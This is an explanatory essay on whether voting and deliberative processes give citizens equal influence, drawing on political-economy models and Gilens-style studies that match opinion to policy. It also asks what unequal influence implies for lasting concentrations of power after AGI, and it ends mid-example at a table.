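# Whether democratic and deliberative processes give everyone's wishes equal weight, and what follows for power after AGI

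## What it means to give everyone's wishes equal weight

Political equality is the idea that members of a community should count as equals when it makes decisions that bind them all. Its best-known expression is the rule of one person, one vote, which is recent. *Political equality* (Beramendi, Besley and Levi, 2022) compared records from 47 countries and found that only a fifth of adult citizens had the right to vote in 1850, while all of them have it today. Citizens' assemblies, in which a lottery picks a group of residents to discuss a public question and make recommendations, are also meant to treat residents as equals. Some proposals for advanced AI go further and would give every human equal weight in an AI's goals.

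A rule that counts each person the same provides formal equality, but it does not by itself ensure equal influence. People have equal influence when a change in any one person's wishes moves the outcome as much as the same change in anyone else's. *Democracy*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines democracy broadly enough to include both. Its definition requires only some kind of equality among the participants at an essential stage of the decision. That may be the "mere formal equality" of one person, one vote, or it may extend to the arguing and coalition building before the vote.

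### One town, two ways of deciding

Suppose a town of 100 people votes on a new bus line and a tax cut, and each proposal needs 51 votes to pass. Ten residents are rich, sixty have middle incomes and thirty are poor. The rich and middle-income residents oppose the bus line and want the tax cut, while the poor want the reverse. The bus line fails by 70 votes to 30, and the tax cut passes by the same margin.

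The ten rich residents got the outcome they wanted in both votes. Their congruence, meaning how often a group gets the outcome it prefers whether or not it caused that outcome, is 100 percent. For the poor it is zero. The votes of the rich made no difference, because if all ten had switched sides, the bus line would still have failed, 40 to 60, and the tax cut would still have passed, 60 to 40. *Power and luck* (2012) centres on the political philosopher Brian Barry's definition of a person's power as the ability to change outcomes "from what they would otherwise have been" in the direction that person desires. By that definition, the ten had no power over either vote and got what they wanted by luck.

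Now suppose the same residents elect a council, with one vote each, but the councillors need campaign money and so do whatever the ten rich residents want. The bus line fails and the tax cut passes, just as under the ballot, and the sixty are as content as before. But if the ten changed their minds and supported the bus line, the council would build it over the objections of the sixty, even though it would have failed under the ballot.

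The sixty's position under the council is what political scientists call "democracy by coincidence", in which ordinary people get what they want because they happen to agree with whoever is really deciding. Gilens argues in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that this is not good enough. One reason may be that, as in the town, people in this position get what they want only as long as the agreement lasts.

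The thirty poor residents are a harder case, because they lose even under the ballot. Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, imagine a place where 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 black voters repeatedly decide whether to keep white supremacy, and every white voter always votes for it. Each black voter plainly has a complaint, but it is less clear that the complaint is about having less individual voting power. A standard measure of voting power, the Penrose-Banzhaf measure, is the probability that one person's vote decides the result if everyone else votes yes or no with even odds. In the town, a resident decides the result when exactly 50 of the other 99 vote yes, which has a probability of C(99,50)/2⁹⁹, or about 8 percent, for the richest resident and the poorest alike. If we use people's actual intentions instead of even odds, the probability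 drops to zero for everyone.

The political theorist Arash Abizadeh disagrees, arguing that a member of a lasting majority has extra power, the "power of numbers", because so many others stand ready to act the same way. Ingham and Kolodny answer with the case of Jones, who prays for rain on exactly those mornings when the newspaper forecasts it. Rain reliably follows the prayers, but Jones has no power over the weather. They argue that to measure someone's power, one has to hold the world fixed up to the moment of the vote and ask what would happen if that person alone voted differently. In their five-voter example, a member of the usual minority has more power than a member of the usual majority because she is more often part of a bare majority.

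If this view is right, a permanent minority can have equal influence and still lose every time. Its members may therefore need to base a complaint on something other than unequal influence, for instance that the policies oppress them.

### Reading influence from the record

Because nobody can rerun a real country's history with one group's wishes changed, researchers use records of government decisions and surveys of what people wanted to calculate congruence and a second quantity, responsiveness. Responsiveness is how much a policy's chance of adoption rises as a group's support for it rises. Suppose that proposals with 20 percent support in some group pass 10 percent of the time, and proposals with 80 percent support pass 40 percent of the time. A 60-point increase in support goes with a 30-point increase in the chance of adoption, so responsiveness is 0.5. In the equation Y = α + βY* +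 e, Y is the outcome, Y* is the group's support, α is a baseline, e stands for everything else, and the slope β is the responsiveness.

Policy can match what citizens want (congruence) without changing when their wishes change (responsiveness), and it can also change with their wishes without matching them. *“Congruence” and “Responsiveness” in the Study of Representation* (Matsusaka, 2025) shows this with an example in which two places both have a minimum wage of $11. In place A, citizens used to want $10 and now want $11, and the government does nothing. It has not responded at all, but its citizens have exactly the wage they want. In place B, citizens used to want $8 and now want $9, and the government raises the wage to $12. It has responded dollar for dollar, but the wage is still $3 higher than its citizens want.

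Responsiveness is also weaker evidence of influence than it looks. Over many of the town council's decisions, the results would match the sixty's support quite well, because the sixty mostly agree with the ten. A β calculated for the sixty alone would be positive even though the councillors ignore them. Researchers usually address this by putting both groups into one equation, so that each slope measures how results change with one group's support when the other's stays the same. This works best when the groups often differ, and much of the research looks at preference gaps, which are differences between two groups' support for a policy. Some studies select proposals by the size of the gap, and others select those that a majority of one group favours and a majority of the other opposes. Scholars dispute whether the combined equation works. WEALTHPOL's *What Do We Know About the Link Between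 Affluence and Political Responsiveness?*, from a research project at Oxford, describes one camp that reads the combined equations as measures of relative influence and another that suspects a statistical problem because the wishes of different income groups rise and fall together so closely.

Equal influence is a demanding standard, and many philosophers would ask for a looser one. Wodak (2023), in *Political Equality of What?*, describes the dominant view as equality of opportunity for influence, under which a resident who could vote but stays home by choice has lost nothing. Beramendi and colleagues draw on the political scientists Robert Dahl and Sidney Verba, who wrote of equal consideration, in which each person's voice gets an equal hearing even if some people then get a more favourable response. This standard allows elected officials to have far more power than voters, provided they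 gain it legitimately and are accountable for how they use it.

Bengtson and Nielsen (2025), in *Having enough of a say*, propose that everyone should have enough influence, whether or not it is equal. They concede that having enough is hard to separate from having an equal amount in politics, because influence is a positional good, meaning its value to one person depends on how much others have. Someone with one vote is a dictator if nobody else has any, but has less power than anyone else if everybody else has two. On this view, unequal influence does not by itself prove an injustice, but it is hard to give some people more influence without making everyone else's worth less.

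### Where the weights can become unequal

In voting, people state their choices and a rule combines them. A ballot usually records which side a person is on but not how much they care, so in a vote on a bus route, a resident who needs the bus to reach a hospital counts the same as a neighbour who mildly dislikes buses. In an election, voters choose officials, who then decide hundreds of questions that were never on the ballot.

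In a deliberative process, people exchange reasons before they decide or advise. Formal equality there means an equal chance of being selected by lottery and the same right to speak. Equal influence is harder to define, because the process is meant to let people change their minds. Few people would object if a participant who brought good figures on bus ridership influenced the group more than one who sat silent, but people would object if the group deferred to that same participant because of money or status.

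With either procedure, one person's wishes can lose weight at several points:

- **Taking part.** Some of the town's poor residents work on polling day. For *Inequality, Political*, an encyclopedia entry, equal political voice does not require that everyone be equally active, only that the people who do speak up are representative of those who do not.
- **The agenda.** Agenda setting means deciding which questions come to a decision at all. If the council's chair leaves the bus line off the ballot, the votes on the tax cut may be perfectly equal and the poor have still lost.
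- **Persuasion.** The ten rich residents might own the local newspaper and talk the sixty into wanting the tax cut. As *On Democratic Equality* points out, dominant groups can use their resources directly in politics and can also shape what other people want. Influence of this kind is very hard to see in a survey, since the sixty report the wish as their own.
- **Enactment.** Residents may vote for the bus line and the council may then decline to fund it.
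- **Carrying out.** The council funds the bus line, and the transport office runs one bus a day.

The law governs only part of this. De jure power is power that the law gives, such as a vote or a seat on the council. De facto power comes from wealth, organisation or force, and it can operate at each of these points while the voting rule stays the same. It can also keep people from using a vote that they formally have. Beramendi and colleagues mention the poll taxes and literacy tests that did this in many US states.

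### AGI and power that lasts

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the work people can do. The charter of the AI company OpenAI defines it similarly, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) classes such definitions as economic. They usefully tie the term to a consequence society cares about, but their weakness is that a machine can displace a worker because it is cheap, without matching the worker's mind.

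Other definitions of AGI cover only cognitive abilities. Google DeepMind's version, which *Pathways to AGI* (2026) sets beside OpenAI's, is AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) likewise tests for the cognitive abilities of a well-educated person and does not consider automation. The economic definition is more useful for a question about power, because rulers and owners need people's work, among other things. That definition concerns what AI could do, so AGI might exist for some time before most employers adopted it.

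Whether AGI already exists depends on the definition. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would look back on AGI as having arrived at "about this time", perhaps with that model. It also reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of general reasoning, called Astra meaningful progress but declined to call it AGI. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, notes that by some older definitions AGI arrived years ago. Helen Toner thinks the term has become so blurred that people who predict a great change should name the milestone they expect to cause it. The milestone that matters for the distribution of power is the point at which AI can do nearly all the work.

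Unequal influence in an ordinary democracy is bad for the losers, but they can still organise, win the next election and repeal a tax cut. Beramendi and colleagues, following the political scientist Adam Przeworski, count the chance of winning on occasion as part of what equal consideration requires. Some writers argue that whoever holds power when AGI arrives would keep it. This would be a form of lock-in, a state in which one distribution of power or set of values becomes very hard to change. If they are right, people whose wishes had too little weight at that moment would have no later chance to correct it. Small inequalities that a democracy can now tolerate would then matter much more.

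### What different kinds of evidence can show

A theoretical model makes its assumptions explicit. It can show that equal votes would lead to unequal influence if, say, organising were easier for small groups than for large ones, but not how often or how strongly that happens.

Statistical comparison of public opinion with policy is the only method that covers hundreds of real decisions, but it has trouble showing what caused them, for the reasons the town's council illustrates. Pollsters tend to ask about controversial questions, so a proposal that powerful people kept off the agenda may not appear in the data. Answers also shift with small changes in wording. Referendums avoid the wording problem because people vote on the actual law, but Matsusaka points out that there are few of them. The opinion studies also mostly miss the richest people. Their "affluent" are people near the 90th percentile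 of income, mostly comfortable professionals. Ordinary surveys barely reach multimillionaires and billionaires, and they seldom ask about wealth together with political views, as WEALTHPOL notes.

Experiments are much better at showing cause. A researcher varies one thing at random, or finds a case where a change in the law varied it, and compares the results. But the outcome is usually something small, like a meeting or a change in turnout, and applying the findings to national policy is guesswork. Studies of group discussion have the same limit. Researchers can record who spoke and whose opinion changed, but the participants are often strangers with little at stake, and the discussion doesn't show whether a government will act on the group's advice.

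Recent political cases include names, dates and sums of money, so we can trace who wanted what and who paid. But a single case gives us nothing to compare it with, and people choose cases to write about because they are striking. The historical record is the only evidence of how long wealth and power have lasted, and for some families and places it covers centuries. Throughout that time, rulers needed other people to farm, fight and collect taxes. How far the record applies to a world with AGI depends on how much of the turnover in power that need caused.

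## Theories of why equal votes may not bring equal influence

The simplest theory of voting predicts that equal votes will favour the many over the rich. In most societies a few very high incomes pull the average well above the median, so more than half of voters earn less than the average. These voters would gain from taxing everyone at the same rate and sharing the money out equally.

*A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (Meltzer and Richard, 1981) presents the standard model of this idea. The government in the model does nothing but tax earnings at a flat rate and pay everyone the same sum. Voters choose the rate, knowing that people work less when taxes are high.

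### Five voters and a tax

Suppose there are five voters with incomes of 10, 20, 30, 50 and 140. The mean income is 50 and the median is 30. A tax at rate t raises (t − t²/2) × 50 per head, and everyone gets an equal share. The t²/2 is the cost of the tax, mainly the work people stop doing, and it grows faster than the rate does. (This is a special case of a formula that Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2013), in *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, use to restate the model.) A voter who earns y ends up with

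(1 − t)y + 50(t − t²/2).

Per unit of increase, a small rise in the tax rate costs this voter y and returns 50(1 − t). The voter's preferred rate makes the two equal, so t = 1 − y/50. For the two richest voters, that rate is zero or below, so they want no tax.

| Income | Preferred tax | Income after a 40% tax |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 22 |
| 20 | 60% | 28 |
| 30 | 40% | 34 |
| 50 | 0% | 46 |
| 140 | 0% | 100 |

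A 40 percent tax beats every alternative by three votes to two, because the three richest voters oppose anything higher and the three poorest oppose anything lower. This is an instance of the median voter result, which holds when the options lie on a single scale and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction.

The voter who earns 30 decides the outcome only because of where the other four stand. If the richest voter came to want an 80 percent tax, the middle preference would rise to 60 percent. So the rule comes fairly close to equal influence, although it ignores how strongly anyone feels.

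If the two poorest people don't vote, the middle voter earns 50, and the tax falls from 40 percent to zero with no change in voting law. A later section describes how researchers have used compulsory voting and franchise extensions to test this prediction.

Meltzer and Richard also predict that taxes rise when the mean income rises relative to the median. If the richest voter's income grew to 240, the mean would be 70 and the median voter would want a tax of 57 percent. But Schakel (2020) notes in *Representing the rich*, a study of policy and public opinion in established democracies, that countries with more unequal market incomes tend to redistribute less, and that growing inequality has not brought growing redistribution.

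That counts against the model, though less than it seems, because the model doesn't predict that every kind of inequality raises taxes. Acemoglu and colleagues compare two societies with a mean income of 4. In the first, a third of people earn 2, a third earn 3 and a third earn 7. In the second, the thirds earn 0, 4 and 8. The second is more unequal, but its median voter earns the mean and so wants no tax, while the first society's median voter wants a tax of 25 percent (with the same t²/2 cost). The model still predicts that taxes should not fall, and will usually rise, when poorer people gain the vote.

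Meltzer and Richard admit that many tests of whether the median voter decides the outcome cannot tell that voter apart from one elsewhere in the income distribution.

### Ignorance and organisation

Meltzer and Richard assume that voters know what they need to know. Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, had already shown why this assumption matters. In his model, parties care only about winning office. If knowledge were perfect and free, a party could not gain by giving up one citizen's vote to win another's, so it would give everyone's preferences the same weight. But acquiring knowledge takes time and money, and most voters have little reason to do it.

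Downs called ignorance of politics a rational response to life in a large democracy. If having the better party in office is worth $1,000 to a voter in an electorate of a million, and every other voter is equally likely to choose either party, as the Penrose-Banzhaf measure assumes, her vote decides the election about once in 1,250 times. Even if hours of study would turn a wrong vote into a right one, her expected gain would be about 80 cents. If the electorate leans slightly to one side, say 52 to 48, her chance of deciding the result is practically zero. The public would gain if everyone were well informed, but each voter gains almost nothing by becoming informed herself.

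When voters are poorly informed, someone with money can influence far more votes than their own by giving undecided voters true but one-sided facts. Parties need money for the same purpose, and they can raise it by selling policy favours. Downs also expected parties to pay extra attention to people who care intensely about one issue, because they are likely to vote on that issue alone.

Downs thought producers would usually beat consumers, even though there are more consumers. A steelworker's whole income depends on the steel industry, so he has good reason to study the steel tariff. Someone who buys a car every ten years has no such reason. The argument doesn't assume that anyone is lazy or corrupt. Downs concluded that unequal influence must follow whenever information is imperfect and wealth is unequal.

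If he is right, the rich should have their biggest advantage on technical questions that few people follow and a smaller one on questions that everyone hears about for free from the news and friends. An equally large advantage on both would suggest that the cost of information is not the main cause.

The economist Mancur Olson, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), explained why consumers don't simply band together. A tariff might cost each of ten million households $3 a year and bring ten firms $2 million each. The households would lose $30 million and the firms would gain $20 million, so the tariff would do more harm than good. If a lobbying campaign costs $500,000, any one of the firms would profit even if it paid for the whole campaign. A household would save at most $3 if the tariff were defeated, whether or not it had helped to fund the opposition. Olson argued that large groups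 organise only when they can compel people to join, as some unions do, or when they offer something that only members get.

Olson's theory predicts that small groups with a lot at stake have an advantage in organising, whether or not their members are rich. Dairy farmers may organise effectively, while wealthy people who share only a dislike of income tax face a free-rider problem. The theory also implies that large groups whose members each have little at stake will stay unorganised unless they can compel people to contribute or offer benefits only to members. Mass movements that depend mostly on conviction, such as the environmental movement, do not fit this prediction well.

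### Who chooses the question

In the example of the tax, the voters could compare any two rates. In practice, someone decides which proposals come to a vote. Suppose the tax is now zero and a chair may put one proposal to the five voters, who can only accept or reject it. If the chair is the richest voter, the chair proposes nothing and the tax stays at zero. If the chair is the poorest, the chair can propose 79 percent. The voter who earns 30 would end up with slightly more than 30 under that tax, so it passes by three votes to two. The result therefore depends on who holds the chair, even though all five votes are equal. The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed this kind of power in the 1970s. Their argument implies that a chair who wants a high rate can push further from the median when a failed vote would leave the median voter worse off. Researchers can check this wherever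 the result of a failed vote is known in advance.

In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, the political scientists Bachrach and Baratz (1963) criticised studies of power in American towns that looked only at who won recorded decisions. A powerful group may instead use a less visible method, "nondecision-making", in which it keeps decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths and procedures. For example, if this stops anyone from proposing a tax on the town's factory, researchers will have no vote on the tax to study.

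Recorded victories can also overstate power. Bachrach and Baratz point out that a president who sends Congress only bills it is likely to accept will see them all pass, which proves nothing about the president's power over Congress.

Almost any absence of conflict could count as a nondecision. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) argues that the term confuses deliberate, hidden control with the general tendency of a political system to favour some issues over others, and that it does little to help empirical work. The objection is fair, but a change in the rules can make the idea testable. Suppose a state starts letting citizens put measures on the ballot by petition. If gatekeepers had been holding back popular proposals, some of those proposals should now appear and pass. If nothing new passes, the gatekeepers probably weren't the obstacle.

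### Investors and contributors

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has a "privileged position" even when it does no lobbying. In a market economy, private owners decide where to invest and how many people to employ. Governments cannot order them to invest or hire, and voters punish governments when jobs disappear, so officials have to keep owners reasonably happy.

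Suppose the richest of the five voters will leave if the tax goes above 10 percent. The mean income of the remaining four would then be 27.5, and a 40 percent tax would leave the median voter, who earns 30, with 26.8, which is less than with no tax. A 10 percent tax that keeps the richest voter in town leaves the median voter with 31.75. The median voter therefore supports 10 percent freely and with good reason, and the richest has not paid anyone for that support. Acemoglu and colleagues similarly list capital flight and tax evasion among the things that can constrain a democracy.

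As with persuasion, an opinion survey would miss this influence, because the median voter now sincerely prefers a low tax. The theory implies that governments will tax things that can move, such as investment, more lightly than things that can't, such as land, and that the difference will grow when moving capital abroad gets easier. If governments often raised taxes on business over its objections without affecting investment, that would be evidence against the theory.

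Lobbying models deal with actual payments. In *Protection for Sale* (1994), the economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman describe a politician who wants campaign contributions but also gives everyone's welfare a weight of a. Organised groups offer contributions that depend on policy, and the politician acts as if each of their members had a weight of 1 + a and everyone else a weight of a. Members of organised groups therefore count twice as much as other people if a is 1, and about 11 percent more if a is 9. The model predicts that organised industries get more tariff protection than similar unorganised ones, which economists can test by comparing the two.

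Organising the poor might not fix this. A 40 percent tax costs the richest of the five voters 40, while the three poorest gain 12, 8 and 4, or 24 in total. In a bidding war, the richest could therefore outbid all three combined.

Schakel, citing the political scientists Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson, expects policy to settle at an average of people's wishes that gives extra weight to the rich, rather than at the median. The unweighted average of the five preferred rates is 36 percent, but it falls to 18 percent if the richest person counts as six people.

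### Why elites gave up the vote, and what they kept

If poor majorities tax the rich, rich elites had a reason not to let them vote. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that elites did so anyway to prevent revolution, and that handouts would not have been enough because nobody would have believed they would last.

Suppose four-fifths of a country's people earn 25 a year and the rest earn 150, for a mean of 50. The tax rate cannot usefully go above 40 percent, because people would then switch to work the state can't tax. If the state taxes income at 40 percent and shares the revenue equally, each poor person would have 35 and each rich person 110. A revolution would destroy half the economy and leave the poor to share the rest, at 31.25 each per year, while the rich would get nothing. The poor can revolt only in some years, when they are organised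 or the state is weak.

In such a year, the rich can offer the full 40 percent tax, but the poor know they will cancel it as soon as the danger passes. If a chance to revolt comes in one year out of ten, and people value next year's income at 90 percent of this year's, the offer is worth about 27 a year on average. That is less than the 31.25 the poor would get by revolting, so they would revolt. The vote is worth 35 a year to them, because a poor majority will set the tax in quiet years too. The rich therefore give the poor the vote.

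If a chance to revolt comes in eight years out of ten, the promise of handouts is worth about 33 a year and the rich can keep power. So a well-organised working class may, oddly, be less likely to win the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may help explain why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of its time, introduced a welfare state.

The cases in between are less clear, since people who expect to get the vote at the next crisis may accept handouts in this one. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) published a correction to the paper, so the broad argument is safer to rely on than any exact threshold.

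On this theory, elites should extend the vote when they fear revolt, and redistribution should follow. Britain widened its franchise in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to about 19 percent in 1927. This fits the theory, though the First World War came in between and would have raised taxes anyway. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that other causes probably played a part, especially in votes for women. These include a change in elite values, rival elite factions looking for new supporters, and pressure from the middle class. Regular extensions of the vote when there was no threat of revolt would favour these explanations over theirs.

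The argument also depends on a real threat of revolt. Goldstein and Salib observe in *Liberalism Forever* that if the risk fell to zero, elites would have no special incentive to share. A later section covers whether AGI would eliminate that risk.

The vote may also carry little real power once it is given. The 2000 model assumes that the elite cannot take the vote back and that the majority then sets the tax. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) drops the assumption that votes settle everything. A reform changes de jure power, which gives the losers a reason to invest in de facto power, and this may offset the reform "partially or even fully". In the five-voter example, if the richest person set the tax at zero before the reform, that person had no need to spend anything on politics. Afterwards a 40 percent tax costs that person 40 a year, so blocking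 it is worthwhile if it costs less than 40. Acemoglu and colleagues mention lobbying, capturing parties, and controlling the local police or armed groups. Where this works, the country is a "captured democracy", which holds real elections but still has economic institutions that suit the elite.

Acemoglu and colleagues studied what happened when countries became democratic, using data on 184 countries from 1960 to 2010. In the long run, tax revenue as a share of GDP was about 16 percent higher, equivalent to a rise from 20 percent of GDP to about 23. So elites did not fully offset the change, at least on taxes. But income inequality did not reliably fall, and it tended to rise in countries where a few people owned most of the land, which the researchers interpret as landowners partly capturing the democratic process.

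Other explanations are possible. The middle class may use its votes to take money from both the rich and the poor. The end of a repressive system can also let some previously excluded people get much richer than others, as probably happened in South Africa after apartheid. In addition, the inequality data are poor, and the study looks for robust correlations without claiming to isolate causes.

The tax result refutes full offset as a general rule. Partial offset is much harder to refute, because nearly any disappointing reform would fit it. To test it properly, researchers would need to observe the investment itself, such as a jump in landowners' spending on parties or private guards soon after a reform.

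### The case for unequal influence

These theories explain how some people come to have more influence than others, but some writers think that some people should have more. John Stuart Mill thought everyone should have a vote but better-educated people should have several. In an 1859 pamphlet, he suggested one for an unskilled labourer, two for a skilled one, and five or six for a member of a profession. Britain let some graduates and business owners vote twice until the middle of the twentieth century.

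Another argument is that equal votes ignore how strongly people feel. If the bus line in the town of 100 is worth $100 to each of the thirty poor residents and costs each of the other seventy $10, it would bring $3,000 of benefit for $700, but an equal vote would reject it. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey make a related case for giving people power over a decision in proportion to their stake in it. Both arguments are egalitarian in a way, since the goal is to count everyone's interests equally instead of everyone's votes. Weighting votes by strength of feeling or by stake would also help the permanent minorities that lose under simple majority rule.

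Defenders of political equality have good replies. If experts get more say, whoever decides who the experts are gains a great deal of power. Extra votes for educated people would also serve those people's own interests. Intensity is hard to measure because anyone can claim to care a lot, and willingness to pay is a bad measure when incomes are unequal. The richest of the five voters would pay up to 40 to avoid the tax and the poorest would pay at most 12 to keep it, but that 12 more than doubles the poorest voter's income. As for stakes, a worker who may lose a job often has more to lose than the shareholder who gets a hearing.

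The defence also has to fit the inequality that actually exists. Downs gives it some support, since in his theory lobbyists have to be experts and parties listen to intense minorities. But most of the mechanisms above reward money, small numbers or control of the agenda, which are not reliably connected with knowledge, feeling or need. Schakel quotes the political theorist Andrew Sabl, who thinks it bad "on any reasonable account" of mass democracy that the rich should regularly sway policy more than the poor do. Someone who agrees with Mill may find that too sweeping, but should still expect equally well-informed rich and poor people to have equal influence, a prediction researchers can check.

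## American studies that match public opinion to policy

The theories in the previous section predict that rich people will often get their way over larger numbers of poorer people, but not how often. For the United States, the best-known figures come from the political scientist Martin Gilens, who compared what people with different incomes told pollsters with what the federal government did afterwards. He concluded in 2005 that when the affluent disagreed with other people, policy was "virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens". In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, the political scientist Enns (2026) counts more than 8,250 academic works that cite this research and argues that its central finding comes from a statistical mistake.

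### Gilens's estimates

Gilens's data cover 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favoured a particular change in national policy, such as giving the president a line-item veto. For each question, he estimated support at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income by fitting a curve to all respondents' answers. He then checked whether the government made the change within four years, which it did in about a third of cases.

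His model is the equation from the first section, Policy = α + β × Preferences, plus an error term. Since a proposal either passes or fails, he applied the equation to log odds. The log odds of a share p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50 percent, 1.39 at 80 percent and −1.39 at 20 percent. So β measures how much the log odds of adoption rise when the log odds of a group's support rise by one.

Across all the proposals, β was 0.31 for the poor (the 10th percentile) and 0.49 for the affluent (the 90th). Gilens thought these figures understated the difference. Support among the affluent had a correlation of 0.84 with support among the poor and 0.94 with support among the middle, so a government that listened only to the affluent would seem to follow everybody.

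To get around this, Gilens kept only the proposals on which the two groups being compared differed by more than 10 percentage points, which left 723 for the poor and the affluent. On these, β was 0.46 for the affluent and 0.02 for the poor. A proposal favoured by 20 percent of the affluent had about a 20 percent chance of adoption, and one favoured by 80 percent had about a 47 percent chance. The same rise in support among the poor moved the chance from 34 percent to 35. Gilens found a similar pattern for middle-income people when they differed from the affluent, and wrote that even people at the 70th income percentile looked powerless.

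In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Benjamin Page used all the proposals but estimated the influence of several groups in one equation. Slanted wording in a survey question pushes rich and poor respondents the same way, which makes their wishes look more alike than they are. Gilens and Page estimated this shared error from 116 sets of near-identical questions. Correcting for it lowered the correlation between the preferences of middle-income and affluent Americans from 0.94 to 0.78.

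With the correction, the estimate was 0.76 for the affluent and 0.03 for average citizens, represented by people at the 50th percentile. The estimate for interest groups, based on the positions of 43 prominent organisations, was 0.56. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens "have little or no independent influence". Several news outlets went further in their headlines and called the United States an oligarchy, a word Gilens and Page had not used for it.

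Gilens and Page's interest-group result fits Mancur Olson's theory of organisation quite well. They estimated a larger effect for business groups than for mass-membership groups such as trade unions, mostly because the data included more business groups. After they adjusted for the number of groups of each kind, the two had roughly equal influence. In *Affluence and Influence* (2012), Gilens also found that social welfare policy matched the wishes of poor and middle-income people better than other policy did, largely because mass-membership groups were active on it.

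Together, these influences explained only about 7 percent of the variation in what the government adopted. Inertia explained part of the rest. Even the proposals the public liked best had only about an even chance of passing.

### A disputed simulation and a near-even score

The political scientist Omar Bashir challenged Gilens and Page's 2014 estimates with a simulation. He generated artificial data resembling theirs, but gave average citizens a true influence of 0.41, more than half that of the affluent. When he applied their method to this data, more than a fifth of the estimates for average citizens came out close to zero. Bashir concluded that chance could easily have produced their result.

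Gilens answered that Bashir had discarded about 95 percent of his artificial datasets, keeping only those in which each group's support, taken alone, was about as closely related to policy as in the real data. In these datasets, average citizens tend to appear to have little influence. Converting the outcomes to yes or no had also reduced the true influence from 0.41 to about 0.30. When Gilens reran the simulation without either step, fewer than 1 percent of the estimates were close to zero.

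Gilens has the stronger argument. To find out how often a country with influential average citizens would produce numbers like his and Page's, one has to count all the simulated countries, including those that look nothing like the United States. But his rerun doesn't test whether he and Page had corrected the survey error by the right amount, and Enns later disputed that they had.

In a simpler comparison, Bashir also looked at 185 proposals on which majorities of middle-income and affluent people took opposite sides. Enns reports in *Reconsidering the Middle* (2015) that the middle got the outcome it wanted 47 percent of the time and the affluent 53 percent. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien also found near-even win rates in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017).

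If the affluent decided everything, they would have won far more than 53 percent of these contests. But the score measures how often policy matched each group's wishes, not how much influence each group had. When the two groups disagreed, middle-income people were more likely than the affluent to oppose change. If they opposed 60 of 100 proposals, and a third of all proposals passed regardless of what anyone wanted, they would get their way on 40 proposals they opposed and 13 they favoured. They would win 53 contests out of 100 with no influence. The actual score of 47 percent for middle-income people and 53 percent for the affluent is therefore compatible with equal influence, but also with a modest advantage for the affluent.

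### Winning by coincidence

In 2015, Enns and Gilens debated how much middle-income Americans lose in practice by lacking influence. Enns pointed out in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that middle-income and affluent support differed by 10 points or less on 82 percent of the proposals. Even on the other 18 percent, the two groups tended to rank proposals in the same order.

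In Enns's example, 52 percent of middle-income people and 40 percent of affluent people want a higher minimum wage, while 72 percent and 60 percent, respectively, want more money for schools. The preference gap between the groups is 12 points on both proposals, but school funding has more support in each group. Governments lack the time and money to do everything popular, so Enns expects school funding to have the better chance whichever group they listen to.

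He then calculated how policy would change if the government responded to the middle instead of the affluent, by applying the β that Gilens had estimated for the affluent, 0.47, to the middle's support. On the proposals with a gap, about two-thirds of the new predictions fell within the margin of error of the old ones. The rest made up only 6 percent of all the proposals in the data. When he did the same for strong Democrats and strong Republicans, using surveys from 1999 to 2002, 55 percent of proposals fell outside the margin. Party therefore seemed to matter much more than income.

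The minimum wage example doesn't quite support Enns, though. A majority of the middle wants the increase and a majority of the affluent opposes it. A government with time for both proposals would pass both if it followed the middle, but only school funding if it followed the affluent. Two groups can therefore rank proposals identically and still disagree about which ones should pass. The margin of error was also wide, so a prediction falling inside it is only weak evidence that the two predictions agree.

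In his response, Gilens accepted that the middle and the affluent often agree. He and Page had already written that ordinary citizens often win, though more as "coincident beneficiaries" than as causes of the victory. But he was not satisfied with how often the middle won, because the affluent were twice as likely as the middle to get the policies they strongly favoured. Enns replied that this comparison covered only 5.1 percent of the proposals. He calculated that if the middle had done as well as the affluent on those, about 20 outcomes would have differed between 1981 and 2004, or 1.1 percent of the total.

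Counting outcomes treats every proposal as equally important. Gilens's examples of issues on which the groups differed included the minimum wage and trade with Japan, and a few decisions of that size could matter more than dozens of minor ones. Enns also conceded that the groups will look more alike in the data than they are if powerful people keep off the agenda proposals that the middle would like.

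### How a preference gap can mislead

Up to this point, both sides had accepted that proposals with a preference gap were the right place to look for unequal influence. Enns rejected that assumption in 2026. A four-policy example shows why. It extends one that a reader posted under a 2026 blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires …”?*

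Suppose policymakers give the poor and the rich equal weight, so each policy's chance of adoption is the average of the two groups' support. In the last column, policy B's chance is 15 points higher and policy C's is 15 points lower, for a reason unrelated to how policymakers weigh the two groups.

| Policy | Poor in favour | Rich in favour | Chance, following the average | Chance after the shift |
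|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 70% | 50% | 65% |
| C | 70% | 30% | 50% | 35% |
| D | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

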